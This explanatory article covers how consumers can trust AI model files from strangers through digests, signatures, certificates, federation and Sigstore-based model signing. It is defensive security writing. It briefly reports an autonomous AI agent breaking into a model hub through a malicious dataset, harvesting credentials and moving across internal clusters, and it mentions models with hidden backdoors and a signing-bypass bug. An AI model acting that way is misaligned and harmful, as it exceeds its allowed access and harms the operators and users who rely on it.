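# Trusting AI models across organisations without bilateral infrastructure agreements: signatures, attestations and their limits

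## Who is in a model supply chain and what a signature tells them

An AI model supply chain is the series of organisations and people that handle a model between its training and its use. The model is a set of files: the weights (the numbers that training produces), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Any such file or set of files is an *artifact*. An artifact's *producer* makes and signs it, and a *consumer* receives and checks it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that uses it.

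Two organisations that deal with each other regularly can make a *bilateral arrangement* by exchanging cryptographic keys, signing a contract, or both. Most people who download an open model have no such arrangement with its producer. Hugging Face, the main public host of open models, offers more than two million of them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, recall that in February 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred models there with hidden code that ran on any machine that loaded them. Digital signatures, signed statements about models and public logs of those statements help a consumer check a model received from a stranger.

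### Five parties and what they can see

Lab A trains a language model and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and fine-tunes the model, meaning it continues the training on a smaller collection of medical texts. Volunteer C quantises B's version, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Hub H hosts all three versions. Hospital D wants to run C's version on its own servers to summarise patients' letters. Apart from the hub's terms of use, no contract links any two of them.

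| Party | What it knows at first hand | What it has to take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Its training data, code and machines | What happens to the model after release |
| Company B | Its own fine-tuning, and the files it downloaded | How Lab A trained the model |
| Volunteer C | The conversion tool and its settings | Whether B really started from Lab A's model, and what B added |
| Hub H | Which account uploaded which bytes, and when | What happened on the uploader's machine |
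| Hospital D | The files it received, and how they behave in its own tests | Everything else |

Company B and Volunteer C are consumers when they receive the files and producers when they release their own versions. Hospital D can see the least of the supply chain, only a web page with an account name, a description and a list of files. Even the author names in the files' history may be unreliable, because the version-control software lets people enter any name. In *Signing commits with GPG*, Hugging Face jokingly invites readers to try this with a celebrity's name.

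### Digests, signatures and certificates

A *digest* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns Lab A's many gigabytes of weights into a string of 64 characters beginning, say, 9f3a. Changing a single byte of the weights produces a different string. Hospital D can therefore compare two huge files by comparing their digests. It still needs to get the correct digest from somebody, and if Hub H supplies both the file and the digest, an intruder at the hub can change both.

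A *public-key signature* deals with that problem. The producer holds two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it hands out. It computes a signature from the private key and the digest, and anyone can then check that signature using the public key and the digest. Lab A signs 9f3a… once, and Company B, Hospital D or a journalist can check the signature without asking Lab A. According to OpenSSF (2025), a successful check confirms that the model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it, while a failed check means that someone may have altered the model or that it is untrusted. The check also fails if the download is broken.

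These assurances depend on the security of the signing algorithm. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether these include any now used to sign models. A hospital that plans to verify the same model again in five years therefore has reason to ask which algorithm its producer chose.

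A *certificate* is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named party, such as Lab A. The named party can also be an automated process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a scheme in which a training job obtains a certificate linked to its own account or its developer's. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.

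Someone also has to vouch for the authority. The chain ends at a *trust root*, a key or certificate that the consumer accepts in advance and uses to check all the others. Hospital D's IT department might, for example, install the authority's own certificate on its servers by hand. The trust root has to reach the consumer by a different route from the one it is used to check. The PyCon talk *Ergonomic codesigning for the Python ecosystem* (2023) explained this with Alice, who publishes a package, and Bob, who installs it. If Bob already knows Alice's public key, he can detect whether the package index has swapped her package. But if he also gets the key from the index, an intruder there can give him an altered package with a new key and a matching signature. Bob also has to know which packages Alice may sign, since trusting her for one is no reason to trust her for another.

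In *Signatures are like backups*, the security engineer Gaynor argues that the hardest part of using signatures is knowing which key to trust for which package. Gaynor also argues that a signature nobody checks provides no assurance, just as backups are worthless to an organisation that never restores from them. Hospital D can get its trust roots directly from each producer or rely on a public authority, and either choice has drawbacks.

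Finally, an *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact. For example, Lab A might sign the statement "the model with digest 9f3a… scored 71% on medical benchmark M". If anyone later changes the score, the signature becomes invalid, but a valid signature doesn't prove the score is correct, since Lab A may have made a mistake or invented it.

### Claims and the people who make them

The *claimant model* is a way of reasoning about that last possibility. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation of an open-source log program, defines four roles, and one organisation may fill several. A *claimant* makes a claim in a signed statement. A *believer* relies on the claim to do something it would not do if the claim were false. A *verifier* can find out whether the claim is true, and an *arbiter* acts when it learns of false claims. With web certificates, the certificate authority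 is the claimant and the browser is the believer. The verifier is the owner of the web domain, because only the owner knows whether it asked for the certificate. The browser's maker is the arbiter, because it can remove a bad authority from its list of trusted ones.

For the benchmark score, Lab A is the claimant, Hospital D is the believer, and anyone with the model and the benchmark can be the verifier, but there is no arbiter who could remove Lab A from any list. Sigsum's *Claimant model*, from another log project, has the same gap in a simpler case, where a publisher signs a digest and states that the data comes from no one else. No official body hears complaints in that case, and a publisher who makes a false claim risks only its reputation.

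The believer can act on a claim immediately and rely on verifiers to expose it later if it is false, or it can wait until someone has verified it. The Trillian document recommends more verification as the possible loss grows. It also requires every claim to be falsifiable, which would rule out "This is a responsible model" but not the benchmark score.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, recommends the claimant model for AI in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). In CoSAI's version, the consumer first decides whether it trusts the identity behind a claim, then checks the signature, and only then may believe the contents. Whether to believe a claim therefore depends mostly on the decision about the signer. If the claim turns out false, the consumer lowers its trust in that signer.

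CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- An *integrity claim* has the form "identity A attests that model X has this digest". Lab A signs the statement that its model has digest 9f3a….
- A *provenance claim* has the form "identity A attests that model X came out of process P with inputs I". Lab A signs the statement that a particular training program, run on particular datasets, produced the model.
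- A *generic property claim* has the form "identity A attests that model X has property P". The benchmark score is one. Parties other than the producer can make such claims too, so a testing company could sign its own score for Lab A's model.

If Lab A publishes a wrong digest or benchmark score, others can detect it by recomputing the digest or rerunning the benchmark. A false account of the training is much harder to expose. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody can repeat a training run bit for bit, because processor scheduling and the order of additions vary slightly, and the differences grow over millions of steps. Two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights, so a mismatch does not prove that Lab A lied. CoSAI's sanction, the loss of trust after a false claim, is therefore weakest for claims about training. Volunteer C's work is easier to check, because quantisation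 can be deterministic, in which case a sceptic could rerun it and compare digests.

### Four questions about one file

Hospital D needs to ask whether the file's bytes are the same as those the producer released, who signed the file, how it was made, and whether it is safe to use.

If D has the right public key, a signature on the file is enough to show that the bytes have not changed between signing and checking. It does not show what happened before signing. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model after training and before publication, so it wants producers to sign as early as they can.

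D can establish who signed a model only as far as its trust root extends. Verifying the signature shows that it was made with a particular private key, and a certificate links that key to a name. A signature made with a stolen key would pass both checks. D also has to decide which name to expect. IBM, for example, has users check that the signature on its models belongs to a specific IBM address, so a valid signature from anyone else fails.

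In the running example, Lab A is well known, but its signature cannot match the file that hospital D downloads, because B's fine-tuning and C's quantisation each changed the bytes. The file matches only Volunteer C's signature, and the hospital has never heard of Volunteer C.

D cannot learn how the file was made from a signature on the file alone. It needs a provenance claim, and must then rely on the word of whoever signed that claim. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing provenance frameworks move trust from the artifact to the party that attests. An attacker who controlled Lab A's training cluster could produce a model with a hidden backdoor and a complete set of valid attestations.

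A signature also doesn't show that a model is safe. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and a producer can sign malware. Google TrustFabric's tutorial *The Claimant Model* uses the example of a phone update, where the phone maker's own security team verifies the digest and version number, and an outside security company analyses the update for malware. Hospital D likewise needs an outside party to analyse the model, or it has to test the model itself.

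### Is a secure hub enough?

There is a reasonable case for putting effort into securing central registries instead of signing. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) presents this case before arguing against it. Nearly everyone downloads software from a few registries, the equivalent of Hub H. Securing them protects all their users at once, whereas signing works only if every producer signs and every consumer checks, and adoption so far is patchy. Modern hubs already do a good deal to protect their users. The security features in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* include two-factor login and scans for malware, leaked passwords and pickle files, a format that can run code on loading.

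Experience with software packages also supports the sceptics. When Python developers discussed *PEP 458*, a proposal to sign downloads from the Python package index PyPI, one participant pointed out that every malicious package then known had come in through a legitimate upload, which signing would not have stopped. Another did not know of anyone who had corrupted the index's stored data in a way that *PEP 458* would detect.

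Kalu and Davis concede part of this. If Hospital D downloads straight from a well-run Hub H over a secure connection, a separate signature can be redundant, since the hub has checked who uploaded the file and delivers it intact. Their case for signatures is based on the other routes files take. They count two parties that have to behave well if the producer hands the file over directly, three if there is a registry in between, and four if there is also a mirror or cache. The registry's login checks and audit logs do not travel with the file.

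Hospital D could easily get the model by one of those other routes. It may use a *mirror*, a nearby copy of the hub that can be out of date. Its IT department may send all downloads through a *proxy* that keeps copies, where a disgruntled employee could replace one. It may find C's model *re-hosted* under another account after C has deleted the original. Or its clinical network may have no internet connection, so a technician carries the files in on a drive. In the first three cases, D could still detect a swapped file by checking it against the digest on the hub's page, if that page still exists. But D would then be relying on the hub for information about the file and would have nothing from the producer.

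The hub also cannot easily share its evidence of who published a file. PyPI can authenticate a publisher through a short-lived credential from the publisher's automated build service. As Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains, PyPI cannot show that credential to others because it is secret. PyPI could publish the facts in the credential, but users would then have to trust PyPI to report them honestly. PyPI added signed attestations to remove that dependence.

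Kalu and Davis offer an argument but no measurements. They use "signing" broadly enough to include a list of digests on the publisher's own authenticated website. They establish that the consumer needs some link to the producer that does not run through the hub, but not that everyone needs a particular signing tool.

Their other point, that registries are less secure than the sceptics assume, has better evidence. In 2013 intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the package registry for the Ruby language, and its operators had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016 a bug there would have let an attacker replace certain uploaded files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an autonomous AI agent got into the model hub through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found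 no evidence of tampering with public models, but did not explain how it had checked. Users could check their own copy of a model only if they held the producer's signature and already knew the producer's key; otherwise they had to rely on the company's statement.

The sceptics are right about which attacks are common. The hundred malicious models of 2024 were ordinary uploads to the hub, and the hub has to scan for such models because a signature cannot detect them. But the sceptics are wrong to infer that the hub's controls are enough. The second participant in the Python discussion drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that without a publisher's signature users cannot decide whether to trust a package based on who uploaded it. As a workaround, most of that participant's colleagues were adopting a private mirror of hand-picked packages, which the registry's own protection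 does not extend to.

A signature protects Hospital D against a malicious hub altering a model only if the hospital got the key from a source other than the hub, checks the signature, and refuses unsigned files, since a dishonest hub can remove a signature. CoSAI therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it writes that this risk is "completely eliminated". The hub can also serve an outdated version with known flaws, whose old signature is still valid. Kalu and Davis list such downgrades among the attacks on registries.

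Some producers already combine the two kinds of protection. *Securing AI supply chains* (Cohere, 2025) announced signatures for all of Cohere's Command models on Hugging Face, a hub that Cohere does not run. NVIDIA marks signed models in its own catalogue with a "Signed" badge. Users who rely on the badge are trusting the catalogue, but they can also verify the signature themselves with NVIDIA's public certificate. A hospital that receives the files on a drive cannot see the badge but can still check the signature.

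## Pairwise key exchange, federation and public trust roots compared

Hospital D can check a signature only if it already holds a trust root that leads to the signer's key. To get one, it can collect keys from each producer separately, join a *multilateral federation* (a group whose members trust one another through a common third party), or rely on a public trust root that comes with the checking software and is the same for everybody.

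### Exchanging keys pair by pair

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving identities to running programs, such as a web service or a training job. An organisation that uses it runs a *trust domain*, a set of names it alone controls, and publishes a *bundle*, a file of the public keys others need to check those names. SPIFFE Federation is the part of the standard that covers how one organisation gets another's bundle. It deals with programs that talk to each other and has no format for signing model files, but two organisations exchanging keys for models would have to settle much the same points.

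Suppose Hospital D wants to recognise programs that Lab A runs:

1. Lab A puts its bundle at a web address, the *bundle endpoint*.
2. An administrator at D enters three settings: the address, the method of authenticating it, and the name of Lab A's trust domain.
3. D's system downloads the bundle, stores it under that name and passes it to the programs that need it.
4. The system then polls the address for changes, at an interval that Lab A suggests or, failing that, every five minutes.

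Polling lets Lab A replace its keys without contacting D. Lab A should publish a new key three to five polling intervals before first using it, so that D still receives it in time if a poll or two fails. This setup only lets D check Lab A's identities. Lab A needs three settings of its own to check D's. To end the relationship, D deletes the bundle and stops polling.

The administrator has to enter the trust domain's name because the bundle does not contain it, and guessing it from the address is dangerous. In the standard's example, Alice, a customer of a web-hosting company, publishes her bundle on the company's site. A partner whose software took the name from the address would accept Alice's keys as the hosting company's. D must also keep each organisation's bundle separate. If it pooled Lab A's keys with Company B's, Company B could vouch for a program that claimed to belong to Lab A.

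D also needs to know that it has reached the real endpoint. The easier of the two standard methods relies on an ordinary web certificate, as a browser does, and needs no further setup. But the link between D and Lab A is then only as secure as the public certificate authorities that D's computers trust. In October 2026, security researcher Helme's *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* described recovering private keys of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Three of the keys were the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Browser makers blocked eight of the company's keys, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026), and Chrome found no rogue certificates in the public logs. On a machine that still trusted eMudhra, an attacker who had guessed such a key and could divert D's traffic could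 have passed off a false bundle as Lab A's.

The other method avoids public authorities. Lab A's endpoint presents a certificate from a SPIFFE trust domain, and D checks it against a bundle it already holds. After the first download, D uses its latest copy of the bundle to check the next one, but it still needs a trustworthy way to get the first copy.

SPIFFE doesn't define how D should get that first copy or learn the three settings. The standard mentions email, websites and internal wikis as possible sources for the settings, but warns that email generally doesn't protect against tampering or impersonation. Anyone who can alter the settings can impersonate every program in Lab A's trust domain, so people at D and Lab A must find a trustworthy way to talk to each other before the cryptography can help. If they have a contract, they probably have one already, but Hospital D and Volunteer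 C do not.

D could try to get Lab A's bundle from Company B instead, since B presumably has it already. The standard permits one trust domain to serve another's bundle, and these links can form a chain, but it discourages long chains because an attacker who takes over one link can supply false keys for the next.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies pairwise exchange to AI agents, programs in which a model acts through software tools. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and swaps public keys with its partners, with no root above them. When an agent sends a request to another organisation, the receiver checks that a partner's authority signed the agent's certificate and that this authority belongs to the organisation named in the certificate. The second check serves the same purpose as SPIFFE's rule against pooling bundles.

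The two researchers simulated eight organisations and ran their attack experiments on two of them. Certificate checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 56% to 100% when the attacker used a certificate from an authority outside the group, and from 75% to 100% when a member's authority vouched for an organisation it did not own. Many of these attacks had failed even without the checks because the agent's model happened to refuse the request, but such refusals are not a reliable defence.

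These results show that the checks work once the keys are in place, but not how hard it is to put them there, since all eight organisations ran inside a single process and the researchers left out key rotation and the distribution of revocations. One of their stated requirements is that another organisation can verify an agent "without prior contact", but this is true only of the agents, because the organisations that run them must exchange keys before the first request. The paper also concerns agents making live requests, so for a downloaded model it offers a way to organise keys but not to sign the files.

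### A common anchor for a group

In a large group, separate agreements between every two members soon become impractical. *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for letting a third party, called a *trust anchor*, mediate. Other authorities, called *intermediates*, can stand between the anchor and the ordinary members. The specification has been final since 17 February 2026.

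Their worked example involves a wiki belonging to LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, and a login service at Umeå University in Sweden. The wiki has to check whether the login service is genuine, although the two organisations may never have dealt with each other.

1. The login service publishes a signed statement about itself, which contains its public keys and points to the authority above it.
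2. Umeå University signs a statement about the login service. SWAMID, the federation of Swedish universities, signs one about Umeå University, and eduGAIN, which connects national federations, signs one about SWAMID.
3. The wiki collects these statements and checks each signature in turn until it reaches eduGAIN, whose key it already has.

The statements together form a *trust chain*. The wiki can check any other member of eduGAIN in the same way without installing another key. An authority can also limit which names may appear below it and how long a chain may be. Accreditation bodies can issue *trust marks*, signed statements that a member meets certain published requirements.

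OpenID Federation federates identity services, the systems that log people in and give programs permission to act for them. It has no format for signing model weights, but Hedberg and colleagues allow other protocols to reuse its components. In principle, a health ministry could run a trust anchor with hospitals and model producers below it, and a model's signature could be traced to that anchor, but someone would first have to define how.

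Such a federation would also need a body that decides whom to admit. Universities had their national federations to build on. Volunteer C, who converts models at home, might not qualify or bother to apply, and then D could not use the federation to check C's file. Even if C joined, D would learn only that C was a member. Hedberg and colleagues point out that their specification largely does not cover trust in the everyday sense of confidence that someone is reliable and secure.

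### A root that comes with the software

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers a public service that any producer can use and any consumer can check against. OpenSSF describes this *public instance* as a community-operated service that it runs for open-source software. Its main parts are a certificate authority, Fulcio, and public logs of certificates and signatures. Fulcio issues the short-lived certificates for *keyless signing*, in which a producer signs with a single-use key tied to an account or an automated workflow. To check such a signature, Hospital D needs Fulcio's root certificate and the logs' public keys, but no key from the producer.

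D gets these few items through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering files securely even if an attacker controls part of the server that hands them out. As Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains, TUF divides the signing between four roles with separate keys:

- The *root* role lists the valid keys for all the roles. Its keys stay offline.
- The *targets* role lists the files on offer with their digests. Here the files are Fulcio's certificate and the logs' keys.
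- The *snapshot* role states which version of these lists is current.
- The *timestamp* role signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is fresh. Its key has to be online all the time.

D starts by installing Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, which has a copy of the root file built in. Cosign then checks the public TUF server for newer versions of the root file, which it accepts only if enough of the root keys have signed them. Next it works through the timestamp, snapshot and targets lists. Finally it downloads the certificate and keys and compares them with the digests in the targets list. Nobody at D has to enter an address or phone a producer.

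An intruder who breaks into the server will most likely find the timestamp key, since that is the one in constant use. The intruder cannot use this key to add a false certificate or approve a new key. The intruder also cannot send D back to an older list, because Cosign rejects version numbers lower than those it has already seen. The intruder could hide a recent change from D by declaring the old lists fresh, but only until those lists expire.

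The root keys need more protection. When Sigstore set them up in 2021, it chose five holders from different companies and regions, who were to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream, as Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* describes. By default, three of the five have to sign any change to the root, so a thief with one or two tokens could not change it.

D still has to trust its copy of Cosign at the start. A doctored copy could contain a doctored root, and every check would then appear to pass. The common root therefore replaces many key exchanges with one careful software installation, which is the kind of work D's IT department has to do anyway.

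### Private instances bring the exchange back

Sigstore's software is open, so Lab A could run its own instance. Sigstore's *Bring-your-own sTUF with TUF* gives several reasons why an organisation might want to. It may want to keep a record of internal builds private, or its employees' email addresses out of a public log. It may also need control of the whole system, including the root keys, for legal reasons.

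Certificates from Lab A's private instance do not chain up to the public root, so D cannot check them until it has Lab A's own root file. The guide requires D to get a trusted copy by a different route from the server that delivers the updates. According to Sigstore, Cosign comes with the trust material for the public instance, but the user has to provide it at least once for any other instance. As with SPIFFE, D and Lab A therefore still need a secure way to hand over the first file.

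*Sigstore in an Isolated Environment* (Petrov, 2026) describes setting up a private Sigstore instance to sign container images (packaged programs) on an internal network. Getting the certificate authority and the logs to run caused no major trouble, but distributing the root did. One ready-made TUF server generated new root keys every time it restarted. Another recorded its digests with a hash function that Cosign does not accept. Kyverno, a tool that can stop unsigned software from starting, could not read the second server's files until Petrov contributed a change to Kyverno.

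Petrov's machines fetched their first root file from the same server that later supplied the updates. That may be acceptable inside one company, which controls the server and the network. Between two organisations, whoever controlled the server during that first fetch could choose the root. This would repeat the mistake of getting a package and its key from the same package index.

Accepting another organisation's private root can also expose the consumer to attack. In January 2026 GCVE's *GHSA-fcv2-xgw5-pqxf* (2026) listed a flaw in an older Sigstore client library that let a malicious TUF server overwrite files on any machine that connected to it. Users of the public instance were safe because a quorum of trusted collaborators validates the files there, but users who had accepted another organisation's root did not have that protection.

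### The count for twenty organisations

Suppose 20 organisations all use one another's models. Pairwise key exchange requires 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 exchanges. Each organisation has to install keys from the other 19, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 installations. With one common root, each organisation installs the root once, which makes 20 installations.

| Organisations | Pairs | One-way settings, pairwise | Installations of one common root |
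|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 8 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 20 |
| 40 | 780 | 1,560 | 40 |

A twenty-first member adds 40 settings to a pairwise arrangement, 20 at the newcomer and one at each of the existing members. Under a common root, it adds one installation. If the original 20 organisations ran private Sigstore instances, each would need the root files of the other 19, and the total would be 380 again.

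With SPIFFE's default of one poll every five minutes, 380 relationships produce about 109,000 small downloads a day across the whole group, which is very little for 20 organisations. The main burden is manual work. For each relationship, somebody has to confirm an address, a name and perhaps a first key over a channel that an attacker can't tamper with, and do it again if the address changes.

The count overstates the advantage of a common root in two ways. First, few organisations deal with all the others. If each of the 20 used models from only three producers, pairwise exchange would need 60 settings, which is quite manageable. Second, the count of 20 installations excludes producers' work. A member of a federation has to enrol with the anchor or an intermediate, and a producer that uses Sigstore's public instance needs an account with an identity provider that Sigstore accepts. That adds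 another 20 steps.

Hospital D publishes no models and may use only two or three, so a common root would save it little effort in exchanging keys. The root helps it more by letting it check a file from Volunteer C, whom it has never met and will probably never hear from.

### Deciding which signers to accept

An attacker can also get a valid certificate from a public authority under the attacker's own name, so D still has to check that the certificate carries the name it expects. Sigstore's *Threat Model* leaves the consumer to decide which names to expect.

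With a common root, each of the 20 organisations therefore still has to decide which of the other 19 to accept as signers, and for which models. That is as many as 380 decisions, the same number as before. Under pairwise exchange, an administrator makes much of the decision by installing a partner's key. With a common root, installing the key and deciding which signers to accept are separate steps, and it is easy to do the first and forget the second.

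The separate decisions are still easier to manage than the keys were. For each producer, D records a name, such as the address of Lab A's release workflow, and the identity provider that should have confirmed it. The name can stay the same for years, even though keys may change every few weeks or even days, according to SPIFFE. Lab A can print the name in a paper or read it out over the phone. A person reading it can also notice if something is wrong, which nobody can do with a string of random characters.

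But D has to learn the right name from somewhere other than Hub H, which is no better a source for names than for keys. An intruder there could change the name on the model's page along with the model. D has this problem whichever trust root it uses.

D could let someone else decide which model producers to trust. A hospital association might publish a list of approved producers, or an accreditation body might issue trust marks. Each of the 20 organisations would then make only one decision, to follow the list, but any mistake in it would affect them all. Small hospitals without a security team may find this trade-off worthwhile. When a model arrives, the consumer has to consider how to write such a list into its *verification policy*, its own rules on whom to accept.

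### Does too much depend on one root?

The main objection to a public root is that it concentrates power and risk in a few organisations. Sigstore, for example, relies on identity providers such as Google and GitHub to confirm who is signing. An intruder who takes over one account can sign anything that others trust that account to sign, and one who takes over a provider can do this for all its accounts.

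Sigstore replies that its certificate authority enters every certificate in a public log, so Lab A can watch for certificates in its name that it did not request. It also recommends two-factor login for every account used for signing. The log helps only if Lab A watches it, and a volunteer may not. Still, pairwise exchange has no comparable log. A thief who copies Lab A's private key can sign a model as Lab A and show it only to Hospital D, and Lab A may never find out. With Sigstore, Hospital D can also accept Lab A's name only from the provider that Lab A uses, so that a break-in at another provider has no effect.

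The certificate authority, Fulcio, is a greater worry. Someone who controlled it could issue a certificate in any producer's name, and D's software would accept it. The root keyholders would then withdraw trust from Fulcio through TUF, and they could mark the time of the break-in so that earlier signatures remained valid. But if an attacker gained control of the root, Sigstore's administrators could not recover. Pairwise exchange has an advantage here, because a key stolen from Lab A can harm only those who rely on Lab A, provided they have kept Lab A's bundle separate from the others.

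A recent flaw in Sigstore shows how a shared system can both harm and help its users. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, reports that Sigstore's software accepted a degenerate public key, for which a single fixed signature is valid for every message. An attacker who stole one login token could have obtained a certificate for that key. Sigstore certificates should stop working after about ten minutes, but the way the software handled timestamps would have let the attacker keep signing as the victim indefinitely. The flaw affected the Go, Rust and Python versions. Chainguard reported it on 22 November, and the maintainers released fixes for all three on the same day.

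One oversight exposed the users of three separate programs, which is a fair argument against concentration, but the repair came the same day. I would not expect 20 organisations with their own signing systems to fix a flaw as quickly. They would probably also share much of the same software, so pairwise keys would not have protected them from a common bug. Users of the public instance still need to install the fixed version of their own client.

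In the web's certificate system, one operator's decision can affect many organisations. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, explains that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject public certificates issued under any authority that uses a P-256 key, a very common type. About one in four unexpired certificates on the web now falls under the rule. The public authorities did not vote on it, and they have to move their customers to other keys in time. Most website owners need to do nothing, however, and all Chrome users get the change at the same time. In a pairwise arrangement, each of the 190 pairs would have to agree on its own replacement. Chrome's rule exempts private authorities that an organisation has added for itself, so those organisations make their own decisions and do the work themselves.

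Some European critics object to Sigstore because its public instance runs on servers in the United States and because a person who signs with an email account discloses that address. Companies may be unwilling to connect their staff directories to such a service, and some fear that doing so would break EU data-protection law. Sigstore also accepts the identity of an automated workflow, which names a project instead of a person, so signers can avoid disclosing an email address. But that workflow usually runs on a large commercial platform, so it does little for those who object to American control.

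The complaint is about who runs the service, and the software already has European users. OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026) describes how Sylva, an open-source telecoms project, uses Sigstore as it prepares for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A European body could run its own instance for a whole sector. If client software included that instance's root by default, consumers would have two roots to install instead of one, and the number of settings for 20 organisations would rise from 20 to 40, a small increase in return for a second operator. If each company ran a private instance instead, the number would return to 380.

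These arrangements can exist side by side. Sigstore advises consumers to decide, when setting policies, which instances they trust and whether they also accept plain public keys. Hospital D has no contract with Lab A, Company B or Volunteer C, and for now only the public root would let it check a signature from any of them without contacting them first. If it later buys support from Company B, the two can exchange keys when they sign the contract, and D can then check B's models even if the public authority has been compromised.

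## Signing a model so that strangers can check it

Hospital D can use a public trust root only if producers sign their models in a format that its software can read. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) defines such a format, in which a single signature file covers a whole model, whatever file format its weights are in (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer wrote that introduction. Lab A can sign a model with one command using model-signing, a free program that reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

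### From four files to one signature

Suppose Lab A's release folder holds four files. Three are the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. The fourth is a *chat template*, a short text file with the rules for turning a conversation into the single stream of text that the model was trained on. Lab A's program then does the following:

1. It computes the digest of each file, by default with SHA-256.
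2. It lists the file names with their digests. This list is the *manifest*.
3. It sorts the files by name, joins their digests and hashes the result. This gives a *root digest*, one fingerprint for the whole model.
4. It puts the manifest and the root digest into an *in-toto statement*. In-toto is an open framework for describing what happens to software on its way to the user, and its statements have a *subject* (the thing described) and a *predicate* (what the signer asserts about it).
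5. It signs the statement and places statement and signature together in an envelope. The envelope format is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
6. It adds the *verification material*, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a *Sigstore bundle*. By default the file's name is model.sig.

With invented digests, shortened to four characters, the manifest might look like this:

| File | Contents | Digest |
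|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights | 9f3a… |
| config.json | Number and size of the model's layers | 27c1… |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text into units | b80e… |
| chat_template.jinja | Rules for laying out a conversation | 5d46… |
| *All four together* | *Root digest* | *e1a7…* |

The signature file is a set of nested layers:

| Layer | Main fields | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore bundle | mediaType, verificationMaterial, dsseEnvelope | Keeps everything needed for the check in one file |
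| DSSE envelope | payload, payloadType, signatures | Joins the statement to its signature |
| In-toto statement | subject, predicateType, predicate | Names the model by its root digest |
| OMS predicate | serialization, resources | Records how the program hashed the files, and lists them |

The envelope stores the statement as encoded text, so a program that changes the spacing in the outer file doesn't break the signature. The signature covers both the statement and its declared type, so nobody can relabel Lab A's signed list of files as another kind of document.

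The program's documentation is inconsistent about the subject field. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the subject as a list of file paths and digests. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, by project contributor ralphbean, gives the root digest as the subject. Li's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (2025) describes a check that compares a separate list of resources and then the overall digest. Anyone writing their own checking software should open a real signature file first. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives a one-line command for this.

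The choice of subject affects security. An experimental version of the format listed every file as a subject. The accompanying note, *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, warned about checkers that take one file at a time and accept it if its digest is among the subjects. Such a checker would miss a deleted file, or two files that had swapped names.

Most of OMS comes from existing standards. CoSAI considered several other ways to write the manifest, including SPDX, an international standard for listing software components, and rejected them because they do more than a model signature needs. It also advises against storing the signature inside the model file, because that would require changing every model format. A separate signature file works with all formats, including future ones.

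### One changed byte

Suppose an intruder at Hub H changes one character of the chat template. Hospital D downloads the model and runs the check. The signature on the statement is still valid, because the intruder did not touch model.sig. D's program then hashes the four files. Three digests match the manifest, but the chat template's digest is 03bc… instead of 5d46…, so the check fails.

The intruder could try to hide the change by writing 03bc… into the manifest, but that alters the signed statement, so the signature no longer matches. Signing a new manifest with another key would not help either, because D has configured its program to check for Lab A's name.

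Red Hat demonstrated the check on IBM's two-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model. Red Hat's engineers signed the model and ran the check, which passed. They then deleted the configuration file and ran the check again, and it failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0 of the program had a bug in its command-line scripts. When verification failed, they also printed that it had passed and returned the exit code for success. An automated pipeline that checked only this code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. D would do well to test its own installation as Red Hat did, by deliberately damaging a signed model and seeing whether verification fails.

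If Lab A signed each file separately, nothing would tie the files together. An intruder could combine January's chat template with March's weights, and every signature would still be valid. Lab A could instead pack the model into one archive and sign that, as publishers of operating systems do, but then D would have to download and check the entire archive even if it needed only part of it.

Red Hat adds that any small change to an archive means signing everything again. A manifest also needs a new signature after every change, so this is a weaker argument for manifests than it sounds. The real saving with a manifest is that D can keep the unchanged files and download only the rest.

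### What the manifest should cover

A producer might sign only the weights, because they make up nearly all of a model's size and most of its value. This *partial signing* leaves a serious gap. In the running example, every patient's letter passes through the chat template before it reaches the model. Someone who can edit the template can change what the model receives, and so how it behaves, without touching the weights or invalidating their signature.

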